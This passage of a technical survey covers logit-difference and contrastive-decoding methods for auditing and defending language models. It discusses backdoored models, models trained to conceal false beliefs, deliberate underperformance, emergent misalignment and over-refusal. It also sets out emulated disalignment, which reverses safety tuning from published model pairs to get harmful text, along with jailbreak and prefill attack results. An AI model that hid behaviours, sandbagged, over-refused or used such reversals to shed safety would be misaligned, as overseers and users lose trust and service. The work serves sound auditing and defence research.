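Suppose the earlier checkpoint gives a careful answer and a careless one with equal probability. The reward is 2 for the careful answer and 0 for the careless one, and β is 1. Then Z is 0.5 · e² + 0.5, or about 4.19, and the tuned model gives the careful answer 88% of the time. The log ratios are 0.57 for the careful answer and −1.43 for the careless one. These values differ from the rewards, but the gap between them is exactly 2, the same as the gap between the rewards.

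This result assumes that training produces the best possible model, which real training does not do. Mitchell and colleagues point out that, by the same algebra, any tuned model is the best possible one for the reward defined by its own log ratio. The ratio therefore describes what training did, which may not be what the developers wanted. If a flawed dataset made a model more reckless, the ratio will favour reckless answers.

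*Emulated Disalignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested this reading on four families of open-weight models. It compared the log ratio between each safety-tuned model and its earlier checkpoint on safe and harmful answers to the same requests. The ratio tended to be higher for the safe answers in every family, as expected if safety tuning had rewarded them.

### Why working token by token is only an approximation

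The derivation applies to whole answers, and changing the strength of the reward changes Z. Computing the new Z would require summing over every possible answer. Programs instead combine the two models' probabilities at each token and rescale them to sum to 1. Mitchell and colleagues use this shortcut, as does every amplification method in this section.

A two-token example shows what the shortcut loses. Suppose each answer is "Rest" or "Walk" followed by "today" or "tomorrow", and the earlier checkpoint gives all four combinations the same probability. The only change from tuning is that the probability of "today" after "Rest" rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Doubling the change means squaring each of the tuned model's probabilities, dividing by the checkpoint's, and rescaling the results so they sum to 1.

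| Answer | Earlier checkpoint | Tuned model | Doubled over whole answers | Doubled token by token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest today | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.614 | 0.494 |
| Rest tomorrow | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| Walk today | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.189 | 0.250 |
| Walk tomorrow | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.189 | 0.250 |

Amplifying the difference over whole answers raises the probability of starting with "Rest" from 50% to 62%, because "Rest" leads to the answer that tuning favoured. The probability stays at 50% when the program amplifies token by token, since tuning didn't change the probabilities for the first word. The program then amplifies "today" only after it has drawn "Rest".

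An exact token-level rule would also have to account for what each token leads to. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) expresses the rule with a term for the value of each partial answer, but computing that value requires the same sum over continuations. The shortcut therefore works best when training changed how answers begin, as safety tuning often does. It is weaker when a failure appears late in an answer that opens normally, because sampling has to reach that point before amplification can help.

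### Enlarging what training changed

Aranguri and Thomas McGrath developed model diff amplification at Goodfire in 2025, and other researchers now also call it logit diff amplification. At each token, the program computes

amplified logit = after + α · (after − before),

where "after" is the tuned model's logit, "before" is the earlier checkpoint's, and α is a positive strength. The tuned model is the target, and the amplified version is the unsafe distribution. If training made a bad answer slightly more likely, amplification makes it much more likely.

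Goodfire tested the method on three problems. The first was emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics. Earlier experiments usually trained only on bad examples, but real datasets more often contain mostly good examples and a few bad ones. Aranguri and McGrath therefore tuned Llama 3.2 1B on various mixtures of good and bad medical advice, then asked the resulting models for help with a marriage. When 5% of the advice was bad, a judge model labelled 1 in 10,000 replies harmful without amplification and 1 in 30 with it. Across the mixtures, amplification made harmful replies 10 to 300 times more common, and it was especially useful when bad advice was a small share of the data.

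The published replies are coherent, which matters because amplification can produce gibberish. Some are simplistic relationship advice that a stricter judge might not have called harmful, but one points towards violence.

The second problem was predicting the effects of a training run before it finishes. During OLMo 2 1B's reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, Aranguri and McGrath tracked its replies to one request for a hurtful remark.

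| Stage of the run | Ordinary sampling | Amplified sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 in 50,000 | not applicable |
| 5% complete | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| 30% complete | 1 in 300 | not stated |
| Finished | 1 in 100 | not stated |

Amplification detected the change after a twentieth of the run, when 50,000 ordinary replies showed no sign of it. A developer could have stopped at that point to look for the cause. But the amplified rate was four times the finished model's, so it predicted the direction of the change but not its size. Several replies labelled harmful also criticised the remark. The test used one mild request to a small model, so it can't show how often amplification would flag a behaviour that never appears in the finished model.

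The third problem was a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger in the prompt. The test model had been trained to repeat a hostile phrase when the trigger was present and to behave normally otherwise. On ordinary prompts without the trigger, the phrase appeared in 1 in 5,000 replies. Amplification raised this to 1 in 50, so an evaluator could discover what the backdoor does without knowing the trigger.

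The starting rate is uncertain because Goodfire found the phrase only once or twice in 10,000 ordinary replies from each backdoored model it tried. With two occurrences, the true increase could be anywhere from about 30-fold to 800-fold. The experiment also worked because the backdoor sometimes produced the phrase without its trigger. Goodfire notes that a perfect backdoor would never do this, and that future tests need a better model.

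Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (September 2025) includes a section on logit diff amplification, so the method has already been used to evaluate commercial models.

If the strength is too low, the behaviour stays rare, and if it is too high, the text becomes incoherent. The right value depends on how far apart the checkpoints are. Goodfire used a strength more than 60 times higher in the training-run test than in the medical-advice test, because a twentieth of a run had barely changed the logits. Reichherzer and colleagues note that a strength marks a position along the path between two models and doesn't measure distance on a common scale. They recommend KL divergence for comparing different training runs.

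### Can reweighting recover the real rates?

Goodfire warns that amplified rates overestimate how common a behaviour is, and its results support this. Amplification multiplied the failure rate by about 330 in the medical-advice test, by about 100 in the backdoor test and probably by more than 600 in the training-run test, so no fixed factor would convert an amplified rate into a real one.

Importance sampling could correct this in principle. Under Goodfire's formula, the target's probability for a token divided by the amplified probability is

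Z · (before / after)^α,

where "before" and "after" are now probabilities and Z is the total used to rescale the amplified probabilities at that token. The program has already computed all of these, so, as Reichherzer and colleagues note, the weights need no further runs of either model.

Amplification could greatly reduce the number of samples needed. If every harmful answer had the same weight, 1,000 amplified samples with a harm rate of 1 in 30 would give an estimate with a relative error of about 17%. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, ordinary sampling would need about 340,000 answers to reach the same relative error.

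Three things stand in the way:

- **Unequal weights.** Amplification makes some failures rarer. In the two-token example, it lowers "Rest tomorrow" from 0.05 to 0.006. If that were the harmful answer, an evaluator would see it in only 6 of 1,000 samples, each with a weight of about 8.
- **Discarded tokens.** In the medical-advice and training-run tests, Goodfire excluded the least likely tokens at each step, up to 5% of the total probability. Amplified sampling could then exclude a token that the target would sometimes use, which breaks the support condition. An evaluator would have to sample again without this exclusion.
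- **Missing failures.** Reweighting can't account for failures that never appear in the amplified samples, which is why it gave Reichherzer and colleagues a far too low estimate in their encryption task.

An evaluator could also measure the failure rate at several strengths and extrapolate to zero, as Pernice and Aranguri did with a less safe copy. Either way, the medical-advice result suggests that the evaluator should also amplify a similar run on clean data as a control, since any training run leaves some difference to enlarge. If harmful replies become just as common in the clean run, the bad data is probably not the cause.

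### Reversing the difference, and what it means for releasing models

Amplification enlarges whatever the latest training added. If that training suppressed a failure, bringing the failure back requires reversing the difference between the model and its earlier checkpoint, as Reichherzer and colleagues did after training a model to write more secure code. Zhou and colleagues found that reversing the change made by safety tuning, without further training, could produce text more harmful than the earlier checkpoint writes by itself. They call this emulated disalignment.

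Zhou and colleagues base their argument about releases on reading the log ratio as a reward. Safety tuning trains a model to avoid certain answers, and the difference between the two checkpoints shows which ones. Better safety tuning makes this difference clearer, so reversing it could do more harm. Developers of open-weight models often publish the base and safety-tuned versions together. When Meta released Llama 2, it argued that open release benefits society if done safely. Zhou and colleagues reply that someone could use the published pair maliciously, a risk its developers did not intend, and they call for developers to reconsider open access even to safety-tuned models.

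Withholding one model of the pair would block one route to unsafe outputs but leave the others open. Anyone with a model's weights can retune it, and Zhou and colleagues cite work by Qi and colleagues showing that very little further tuning can weaken safety training. Removing the refusal direction, as in the abliterated copy of Qwen, also needs only one model. A base model released alone already complies with many harmful requests because it never had safety tuning.

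The contrast is easier for an attacker to share and use than retuning because it requires no training data or training run. These advantages matter less as retuning gets easier, and running two models for every token takes compute that a retuned model doesn't need.

Withholding the earlier checkpoint also has a downside for safety, because outside auditors need it for model diff amplification and some of the related methods below. For open-weight models, the reply about retuning seems right that the decision that matters is whether to release capable weights at all, and that withholding the earlier checkpoint mainly hinders auditors.

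Zhou and colleagues' argument is stronger for models available only through an online service. Combining two models requires their next-token probabilities but not their weights. A service that returned full probabilities for both a safety-tuned model and its earlier checkpoint could therefore leave the pair open to misuse, even though users can't retune either model. Zhou and colleagues leave such services to future work. A provider can reduce the risk by returning only a few probabilities per token or by keeping the earlier checkpoint off the service.

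### Reading what a model learned

The auditing methods published in 2026 use the same difference more broadly, to find out what a tuned model learned in training when the auditor hasn't seen the data. The methods vary in when they use the difference.

| Method | Use of the difference | What the auditor reads | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding diffing | Amplified while the model writes | Generated text | Earlier checkpoint |
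| Adversarial decoding | Amplified while the model writes | Generated text | Earlier checkpoint, or a model with a safety prompt |
| Diff Mining | Measured on existing text | A list of words | Earlier checkpoint |
| Perplexity differencing | Used to rank finished text | The highest-ranked text | Earlier checkpoint, or a model from another family |

**Contrastive decoding diffing.** *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (Brzozowski, Dubanowska et al., 2026) uses Goodfire's formula with different prompts. The prompts have no chat formatting, so the model continues raw text, and they are either empty or a single word such as "The". The earlier checkpoint spreads its probability over many continuations of these prompts, so whatever training added has more influence on the output. The method also discards tokens whose probability under the tuned model is less than a tenth of the most likely token's,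 the same cut-off as in *Contrastive Decoding*.

Brzozowski and colleagues tested models of 1 to 32 billion parameters that other researchers had trained on invented facts, such as a false account of a drug approval. For each model, they generated 50 texts, had a language model summarise them, and used a grader to score the summary from 1 to 5. A score of 4 required at least two specific facts, such as exact names or numbers. Contrastive decoding diffing averaged 4 or more on 16 of the 20 combinations of model and topic, and reached 4 on all 20 when a different model wrote the summaries. An older method that reads differences in activations averaged 2.4 overall and usually identified only the general subject.

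Their ablations show how much of this came from the contrast. The table gives average scores with and without it, for three cut-offs.

| Model | Cut-off, as a share of the top token's probability | No contrast | Contrast at strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 1B | None | 2.84 | 3.60 |
| Gemma, 1B | One tenth | 3.71 | 4.31 |
| Gemma, 1B | One half | 3.44 | 3.89 |
| Qwen, 32B | None | 3.13 | 3.96 |
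| Qwen, 32B | One tenth | 1.82 | 3.49 |
| Qwen, 32B | One half | 1.62 | 1.00 |

On the small model, vague openings and ordinary sampling already recovered much of the training content. The contrast added more on the large model at the standard cut-off, but dropping the cut-off also helped. Brzozowski and colleagues explain that the larger model spreads its probability over more words, so the words that training added often fall below the cut-off. A high cut-off is unsuitable for finding rare failures for the same reason.

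The method also recovered a detail that nobody had deliberately planted. Recovered texts on all five topics kept mentioning a Dr. Elena Rodriguez, described variously as a baking researcher, a drug regulator and an expert on Roman concrete. The language model that wrote the training documents had invented her and reused her across topics. On four topics, she appeared in 25% to 56% of the training documents and 14% to 48% of the recovered texts. On baking, she appeared in 0.5% of the training documents and 49% of the recovered texts, so the amplified frequency overstated the true one by a factor of almost 100.

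**Adversarial decoding.** *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* also amplifies the logit difference during generation, to expose words that are normally too improbable to appear. The paper tests this on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with 14 implanted behaviours, all trained not to admit to them. The technique performed as well as the paper's second method, which isolates the main direction of change in the weights and requires full access to the model.

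The method also worked without the earlier checkpoint, by contrasting the tuned model with a reference given a safety prompt. This version resembles the prompted construction in BLOOM-WILT and can be used on models whose developers publish only the final version. The paper's interpretation is that tuning had suppressed safety-related words in a way that the contrast could recover. However, writing a safety prompt requires some idea of what to look for, so this version loses part of the advantage of using a checkpoint.

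Amplification can fail when training raises the probability of the relevant words but leaves it tiny, because the strength needed to make those words appear may also make the text incoherent. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West et al., 2026) avoids this problem by not generating text. It runs both models on ordinary web text and, at each position, lists the 100 tokens whose logits training raised the most. The tokens that appear most often across these lists characterize what the training changed. About 1,000 passages of 30 tokens each are enough to find them.

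The hardest test of Diff Mining was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from an auditing exercise. Its creators had trained it to hold 52 false beliefs about what the reward models used in training prefer, then trained it to conceal them. One belief was that recipes score higher if they include chocolate, even where it makes no sense. A single pass of Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the 52, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language. Other texts revealed more. For example, Spanish or multilingual text brought out colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish.

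These matches are easier to make for someone who already knows the beliefs. The token "chocolate" is a useful clue, but an auditor would learn very little from "math", which Kocher and colleagues matched to a belief that reward models like reassurance about mathematics being difficult. They also tested the tokens on a set of other tuned models, using an auditing agent that was not given the answers. The agent could question both versions of a model, and it identified the training subject more accurately when it also had the token list.

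They also showed that the differences can be separated by topic. One model had learned false facts about both baking and comments in Python code. Grouping tokens that rose together produced one group about baking, another about code, and a third almost entirely of fragments in capitals from the training documents' headings. Kocher and colleagues recommend the method as an early step in an audit. It suggests what to investigate, but the auditor still has to find out how the model behaves.

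**Perplexity differencing** generates text from the tuned model alone and uses a reference model only to score it afterwards. The auditor has the tuned model complete about 10,000 three-token openings taken from general text. Both models then score the completions, and the auditor reads those that are far more probable under the tuned model than under the reference model. The models don't need a common vocabulary because they score finished text.

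The reference model can come from a different developer. On AuditBench, an auditing agent with access to the highest-ranked completions identified the hidden behaviour about 73% of the time, and most of the benefit remained when an unrelated OLMo model replaced the earlier checkpoint. This weakens the claim that auditors depend on developers to publish checkpoints, at least for behaviours that show up in ordinary text. But the method can't find behaviours that don't appear in the tuned model's samples, because it only ranks samples and doesn't make rare ones more common.

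### Test models that give themselves away

Almost all this evidence comes from models that researchers altered on purpose, so they knew what an audit should find. Such models may be much easier to audit than real ones. Kocher and colleagues cite Minder and colleagues, who argue that narrow tuning leaves unrealistically clear traces. For example, a model trained on thousands of documents about one baking technique becomes slightly more likely to mention cake whatever the topic.

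The perplexity differencing results support the same conclusion. The method revealed the trained behaviour in most of 76 altered models, including backdoored models that had not received their trigger. If a supposedly hidden behaviour appears after three random words, the model is a poor stand-in for one that deliberately hides its aims. A method could do very well on these tests and still miss a capable, deceptive model that behaves differently only when it has reason to.

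Some altered models, such as those that deliberately underperform on certain tasks, are harder to audit. In one exercise, a team had to decide which of five models were underperforming deliberately, and classified only one correctly. Perplexity differencing also failed on such models. In one of them, it missed the underperformance but found an overuse of double negatives that the creators had added as a distraction.

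Mixing ordinary text into the training data makes the tests more realistic, because it dilutes the traces. Kocher and colleagues mixed in up to two parts ordinary text per part of special material, and Diff Mining outperformed the activation-based method by a wide margin at every ratio. But even the most diluted models had learned only one unusual thing, whereas tuning a commercial model changes its tone, formatting, refusals and skills at once. A harmful side effect would have to stand out among those changes. Developers can narrow the search by comparing checkpoints saved shortly before and after a particular dataset enters training, but outsiders seldom have those checkpoints.

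A little evidence comes from ordinary tuning, where nobody had planted a behavior for an auditor to find. When perplexity differencing was used to compare the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B with its base version, many of the highest-ranked completions referred to Chinese law, regulation or official political positions. The same comparison on other Qwen models did not show this pattern.

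## Subtracting an unsafe distribution to make a model safer

*DExperts* needed a separately tuned anti-expert to make GPT-2 less toxic. Adversarial Contrastive Decoding (ACD), a newer defence described in *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), needs no second model. It runs the target model under two opposite system prompts and subtracts the logits from the unsafe one. BLOOM-WILT also prompts a model to misbehave, but it adds the resulting log-probabilities instead of subtracting them.

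### How ACD trains its two prompts

Both are soft prompts, meaning lists of numbers that enter the model where the numerical form of ordinary words would go. They needn't correspond to any real words, so a program can adjust them gradually while the model's weights stay fixed. The training has five steps:

1. ChatGPT writes 100 harmless and 100 harmful instructions.
2. A model without safety tuning answers each one under a safe system prompt, an opposite one and none at all, which gives 600 pairs of instructions and answers.
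3. Starting from a handwritten safe prompt, the program adjusts the numbers so that refusals of harmful instructions become more likely and compliant answers less likely.
4. It trains the unsafe prompt in the same way with the two goals swapped.
5. Throughout, it also trains both prompts to keep ordinary answers to the harmless instructions likely.

The training takes a few GPU minutes per model. At each token, the program then computes

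score = (logit under the safe prompt) − α · (logit under the unsafe prompt).

Zhang and colleagues recommend an α of 0.4 or 0.5, because safety first rose and then fell as they increased it. They explain that a large α suppresses useful tokens too. The formula's weights add up to 1 − α instead of 1, so it weakens even preferences the two prompts share. If both prompts give one token a probability of 99% and another 1%, an α of 0.5 changes these to 91% and 9%, and an α of 1 cancels everything the prompts agree on.

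### What ACD gained

The main experiment tested seven models on 100 harmful requests from each of five benchmarks. ChatGPT judged whether each answer was harmless. The table gives the average share of harmless answers.

| Model | Handwritten safe prompt | Handwritten opposite prompt subtracted | ACD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, uncensored | 50.4% | 84.4% | 92.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, uncensored | 72.0% | 85.6% | 98.6% |
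| Bloom 7B | 41.6% | 56.2% | 75.6% |
| Guanaco 7B | 72.6% | 83.0% | 92.2% |
| Guanaco 13B | 78.6% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Vicuna 13B | 92.2% | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 92.4% | 96.0% | 97.2% |
| Average | 71.4% | 84.4% | 92.4% |

Most of the gain came on models with little safety training. Two models that Meta had safety-tuned already gave harmless answers at least 98% of the time on three of the benchmarks, and ACD raised this to 100%.

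Jailbreaks left more room for improvement. In the extended version of the paper, *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions* (2024), ACD raised Mistral's share of harmless answers from 21% to 75% against the AIM jailbreak and from 44% to 96% against the Refusal Suppression jailbreak.

The utility tests ran three models on 100 general instructions and 100 questions that invite common misconceptions. A judge compared the answers to the general instructions with those of text-davinci-003, an old OpenAI model. The two uncensored Llama models won about as often with ACD as without it (83% in both cases for one, 89% with and 88% without for the other), but Guanaco 7B's win rate fell from 92% to 85%. Guanaco's share of truthful answers also fell, from 47% to 45%, while the other two models' shares stayed the same. With only 100 instructions, the seven-point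 drop could be chance. More importantly, neither test focuses on harmless requests that sound dangerous, where a safety method is most likely to do damage.

### Why the negative side has to be bad in the right way

Subtraction removes whatever the two distributions share, including correct predictions. Li and colleagues give the example of "unicorn", which their models split into "unic" and "orn". After "unic", the large and small models both give "orn" a probability of about 99%, so the difference in log-probability is only 0.0006 and bad continuations score higher. The plausibility cut-off in *Contrastive Decoding* prevents this by leaving "orn" as the only candidate.

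Subtracting a worse model doesn't always give better results. Li and colleagues recommend subtracting a small model from the same family as the large one because it exaggerates the large model's faults. Text quality suffered when they used n-gram models, which predict each word from counts of short word sequences. N-gram models make so many other kinds of errors that subtracting them doesn't single out the large model's faults.

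For safety, the most important shared element is willingness to answer. An unsafe prompt makes the model comply with every request, and complying is correct for most of them. *Please refuse to answer me!* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses the question "How do I kill someone in Call of Duty?", which is about a video game but resembles a request for help with murder. The next table applies ACD's formula to invented refusal probabilities, with α = 0.5.

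| Request | Refusal, safe prompt | Refusal, unsafe prompt | Refusal after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a real murder | 95% | 2% | 99% |
| Killing a player in the game | 40% | 2% | 82% |
| A bread recipe | 0.1% | 0.1% | 3% |

The model is more likely to refuse the game question under the safe prompt than under the unsafe one. The formula amplifies this difference as it would for a dangerous question, so a model that would probably answer will probably refuse instead. For the bread recipe, both prompts give the same probability of refusal, so the small rise in that probability comes only from the flattening described above, and greedy decoding would still give the recipe.

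The fifth training step should reduce this problem by making the model respond similarly to harmless instructions under the two prompts. It is uncertain whether 100 such instructions are enough for requests as ambiguous as the game question, because Zhang and colleagues do not report testing this.

The safe side also matters. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the two uncensored models by replacing one prompt at a time. The table shows the share of harmless answers, averaged over three benchmarks.

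| Positive side | Negative side | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained safe prompt | Trained unsafe prompt | 94.7% | 99.3% |
| Trained safe prompt | Handwritten unsafe prompt | 88.0% | 97.7% |
| Trained safe prompt | No prompt | 79.3% | 97.3% |
| Handwritten safe prompt | Trained unsafe prompt | 83.7% | 90.3% |
| No prompt | Trained unsafe prompt | 17.3% | 17.3% |

On both models, using a handwritten prompt in place of the trained safe prompt did more harm than doing the same for the unsafe prompt. In the last row, subtracting a strongly unsafe distribution left most answers harmful. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a weak contrast, since a model without safety tuning already tends to comply when it has no prompt. A defender can't rely on subtraction to supply refusals that the positive side rarely produces.

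### A model tuned on harmful answers

*SafeInfer* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2024) gets its unsafe distribution by fine-tuning a copy of the model on harmful questions with harmful answers. It then combines subtracting this distribution with activation steering.

SafeInfer first steers the target model. It averages the outputs of selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens, over prompts that pair harmful questions with safe answers. It then sums these averages into a safety vector and adds the vector to the target's activations.

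The subtraction has an extra step intended to protect ordinary behaviour. For each token, the program takes the higher of the steered target's probability and the harmful copy's. It rescales the results and subtracts this combined distribution from the target with a weight of 0.99. Where the target's probability is higher, the combined distribution repeats it, so apart from the rescaling, the harmful copy affects only tokens it makes more likely than the target does.

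Banerjee and colleagues tested each part separately on six sets of harmful questions. These are the average shares of answers that GPT-4 judged harmful.

| Method | Llama 2 7B chat | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 29.6% | 58.9% |
| Safety vector only | 20.4% | 55.5% |
| Subtraction only | 4.3% | 34.9% |
| Both | 3.1% | 31.7% |

Subtraction accounted for most of the reduction in harmful answers on both models, though nearly a third of Mistral's answers were still harmful. The training examples came from one of the six question sets, so the result on that set is weaker evidence. SafeInfer also made five published jailbreaks (GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, DeepInception and GPTFuzzer) less effective. On Llama 2, their success rates on one benchmark fell from 29–52% to 0–7%.

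General ability hardly changed. Llama 2's score fell from 46.9 to 46.5 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 22.3 to 22.1 on grade-school maths.

### Penalising what the base model favours

A third option is to subtract the base model's distribution, which requires no harmful training data. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) studied why safety tuning mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. They found that on harmful requests, the KL divergence between the tuned and base versions of Llama 3.1 8B was about 1.8 nats at the start of the answer and about 0.5 later. They argue that the training signal weakens with position, so safety tuning doesn't fully change the model's preferences for later tokens.

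Their defence looks for base-favoured tokens, which are those with a higher probability under the base model than under the tuned one. It lowers each such token's logit by

α · (base logit − tuned logit).

A penalised token's new logit is (1 + α) times the tuned logit minus α times the base logit. This is Goodfire's amplification formula, applied only to tokens that tuning made less likely. Bach and colleagues use it to strengthen safety tuning.

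Bach and colleagues tested the defence on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with prefill attacks, which force an answer to begin with compliant words. The success rate fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, but these prefills were only four tokens long. Longer prefills succeeded 90.1% of the time against the same undefended model, and they tested those only against a different version of the defence, which trains the penalty into the weights so that the base model needn't run alongside. That version reduced the success rate to 14.8%.

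The decoding defence changed seven of nine utility scores by less than one point. MMLU fell by 1.2 points and ToxiGen, a test involving hateful language, fell by 4.7. Most of these benchmarks use multiple-choice or very short answers, so they are a poor measure of whether the defence damages longer prose.

Such damage is plausible because the base-favoured tokens were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words, which good answers also need. The penalty raised the divergence from the base model on harmful requests to between 6 and 10 nats. An attack also fails if the model writes nonsense, so a success rate of 0.2% is hard to interpret without a measure of how readable the answers were.

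### Over-refusal

The main criticism of these defences is over-refusal, where a model declines harmless requests because they look harmful. Researchers often measure it with XSTest, which includes harmless questions that contain alarming words. Banerjee and colleagues found that SafeInfer raised Llama 2's rate of unnecessary refusals on XSTest from 17.8% to 20.1% and left Mistral's at 5.2%. SafeDecoding, an earlier method that uses a safety-tuned copy of the model to boost refusals, raised Llama 2's rate to 80.3%. The paper describes its scoring unclearly, so the large gap between the two methods is more reliable than the exact rates.

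The damage also varies between models. Wang and colleagues found that steering with a small, safer model barely changed Llama 2's unnecessary refusals. When Qi and colleagues ran the same method on Llama 3, its refusals of harmless requests rose from 33% to 72%.

Qi and colleagues argue that no fixed direction can work for every request, since a harmful request calls for more refusal and a misread harmless one for less. Their method, adaptive contrastive decoding (AdaCD), chooses between the two at each of the first few tokens:

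1. The model computes next-token probabilities for the request alone, and again with a system prompt that tells it to refuse.
2. The program subtracts the first set of logits from the second and applies softmax. The result is a distribution concentrated on words that begin refusals.
3. If the model is about as inclined to refuse without the prompt as with it, the program adds this refusal distribution. Otherwise, it subtracts it.

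Step 3 requires that the most likely token under the refusal prompt also be the most likely without it, and that the model's top probability without the prompt be at least 0.9 times its top probability with it.

On the Call of Duty question, Qwen3-8B began with "I", as in an apology, 60.8% of the time. "Kill" and "Sure", which begin real answers, had probabilities of 0.87% and 0.41%. If the refusal prompt raised "I" to nearly 100%, the first condition would hold but the second would fail, because 60.8% is well below nine-tenths of that, so the program would subtract. After subtraction, the probability of "Kill" was 90.3% and that of "Sure" was 9.7%.

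The next table averages results for Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen3 over three sets of harmless requests that models tend to refuse and three sets of malicious ones.

| Method | Harmless requests refused | Malicious requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 29.5% | 99.48% |
| Always add refusal | 48.0% | 99.85% |
| Always subtract refusal | 14.8% | 97.48% |
| AdaCD | 19.2% | 99.55% |

Always subtracting led to the fewest unnecessary refusals, but the model failed to refuse about five times as many malicious requests as it did without intervention. AdaCD reduced unnecessary refusals by about two-thirds as much, without that increase on average. However, it lowered Llama 3's refusal rate on one set of malicious requests from 98.9% to 97.3%.

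The row for always adding refusal suggests that ACD may have the same problem, since it also pushes every request in the same direction. This evidence is indirect, because Qi and colleagues did not test ACD and their refusal prompt was not trained to spare harmless requests.

AdaCD treats disagreement between the two prompts as a sign that the request is harmless, but a successful jailbreak would produce the same disagreement by making the unprompted model comply. AdaCD might then subtract refusal when the model should refuse. The results don't show how serious this weakness is, because the malicious test sets contained direct requests, which the models refused almost every time anyway.

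### Intervening only when an answer looks unsafe

Value-filtered decoding uses no unsafe distribution and intervenes only when the target model's answer no longer seems likely to end safely. In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) train a small classifier on the model's activations to predict V, the probability that the finished answer will be safe. The program draws a token from the target as usual and keeps it if V stays at or above a threshold, c. Otherwise, it draws again. If every draw in a batch fails, it keeps the one with the highest V.

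This rule allows a limit on unnecessary interventions, meaning changes to answers that would have been safe anyway. Let p be the target's probability of answering a particular prompt safely. The odds of harm start at (1 − p) / p and change with each token. Among answers that end safely, the average of these odds does not rise as the answer goes on. A standard result called Ville's inequality then says that the odds can reach k times their starting value in at most 1/k of such answers. The filter first acts when V falls below c, which means that the odds have passed (1 − c) / c. The share of safe answers it disturbs is therefore at most

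[c / (1 − c)] · [(1 − p) / p].

If the model answers safely 95% of the time, a threshold of 0.5 disturbs at most 5.3% of its safe answers, and a threshold of 0.8 disturbs at most 21%.

The limit assumes that V is exactly right. A trained classifier makes errors, so Einbinder and colleagues instead set the threshold using a separate collection of safe answers. The measured rate of unnecessary interventions then closely matched the rate they chose.

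In one comparison on three datasets, the filter raised the share of harmless answers from 84%, 76% and 86% to about 93% on all three. The settings used allowed unnecessary interventions in 45%, 85% and 65% of safe answers, so they weren't very selective. However, an intervention may replace only one token, and across the experiments the filtered answers stayed closer to the target model's own than those of three other methods that used the same classifier. The same Llama model labelled the training data and judged the results, which may have favoured all four methods. None of the other three methods subtracted an unsafe distribution, so the experiments don't show whether filtering works better than ACD or SafeInfer.

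A defender could combine the two approaches by starting to subtract only when V falls below the threshold. The same limit would apply, because it covers how often any intervention begins on a safe answer. But the limit is an average over all prompts, so a classifier that reacts to words like "kill" could stay within it while intervening in most answers to the few people who ask about video games.

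## What each construction costs to build and run

Building an unsafe distribution takes compute, and using it takes more for every token it helps choose. The compute needed at run time matters most to defenders, who need it for every answer they serve, whereas evaluators need it only for test samples. Limited access to the target model can rule out a construction regardless of how much compute it needs.

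| Construction | Access to the target | Data and training | Extra weight memory | Passes per token | Vocabulary | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second prompt | Full logits | A written prompt | None | 2 of the target | Always matches | Developers, auditors with logits |
| Steering vector | Weights and activations | A few hundred example requests, no training | Almost none | 1 of the target, or 2 to mix with it | Always matches | Developers, anyone if the weights are public |
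| Less safe copy | Weights to make it, full logits to run it | Harmful examples to tune on, or a refusal direction to remove | Same as the target | 2 at full size | Always matches | Developers, anyone if the weights are public |
| Small pair's logit difference | Full logits | Tuning data for one small model, or an existing pair | 20% for a 7B pair and a 70B target | 1 of the target, 2 of small models | Must match, unless a program converts to bytes | Developers, auditors with logits |
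| Earlier checkpoint | Full logits from both versions | None | Same as the target | 2 at full size | Usually matches | Developers, auditors if the developer shares the checkpoint |

No construction works properly with only the top few log-probabilities. An ordinary API user receives only text, so they can put the prompt in the conversation and read the replies, but can't mix or reweight the token probabilities.

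### Estimates from parameter counts

A model does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so its compute is about proportional to its size. At the usual 16 bits per weight, every billion parameters takes 2 GB of memory. The next table uses these rules to compare each set-up with the target model alone.

| Set-up | Parameters run per token | Compute | Weight memory |
|---|---|---|---|
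| 70B target, two 7B proxies | 84B | 1.20 times | 168 GB, up from 140 GB |
| 13B target, two 7B proxies | 27B | 2.08 times | 54 GB, up from 26 GB |
| 70B target, second prompt | 140B | 2 times | 140 GB |
| 70B target, full-size copy or checkpoint | 140B | 2 times | 280 GB |
| 70B target, steering alone | 70B | 1 time | 140 GB |
| 70B target, steering mixed with the target | 140B | 2 times | 140 GB |

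A pair of small models takes less compute than a full-size copy only if each is less than half the target's size. For the 13B target, the pair of 7B models adds 14 billion parameters, while a full-size copy would add 13 billion. An evaluator who already has a less safe 13B copy would gain nothing from using the pair.

Some full-size copies can share the target's weights. Developers often tune a model by training only a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, so a program can keep one set of main weights in memory and run it with and without the adapter. An abliterated copy doesn't need separate weights either, because the program can remove the refusal direction from the activations while the model runs. Both options still take two passes per token.

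Steering takes only one forward pass per token if the evaluator just wants to read the steered answers. Averaging the steered model's probabilities with the target's takes a second pass per token. Importance sampling requires the target's probability for each token the steered model wrote.

### Measured running times

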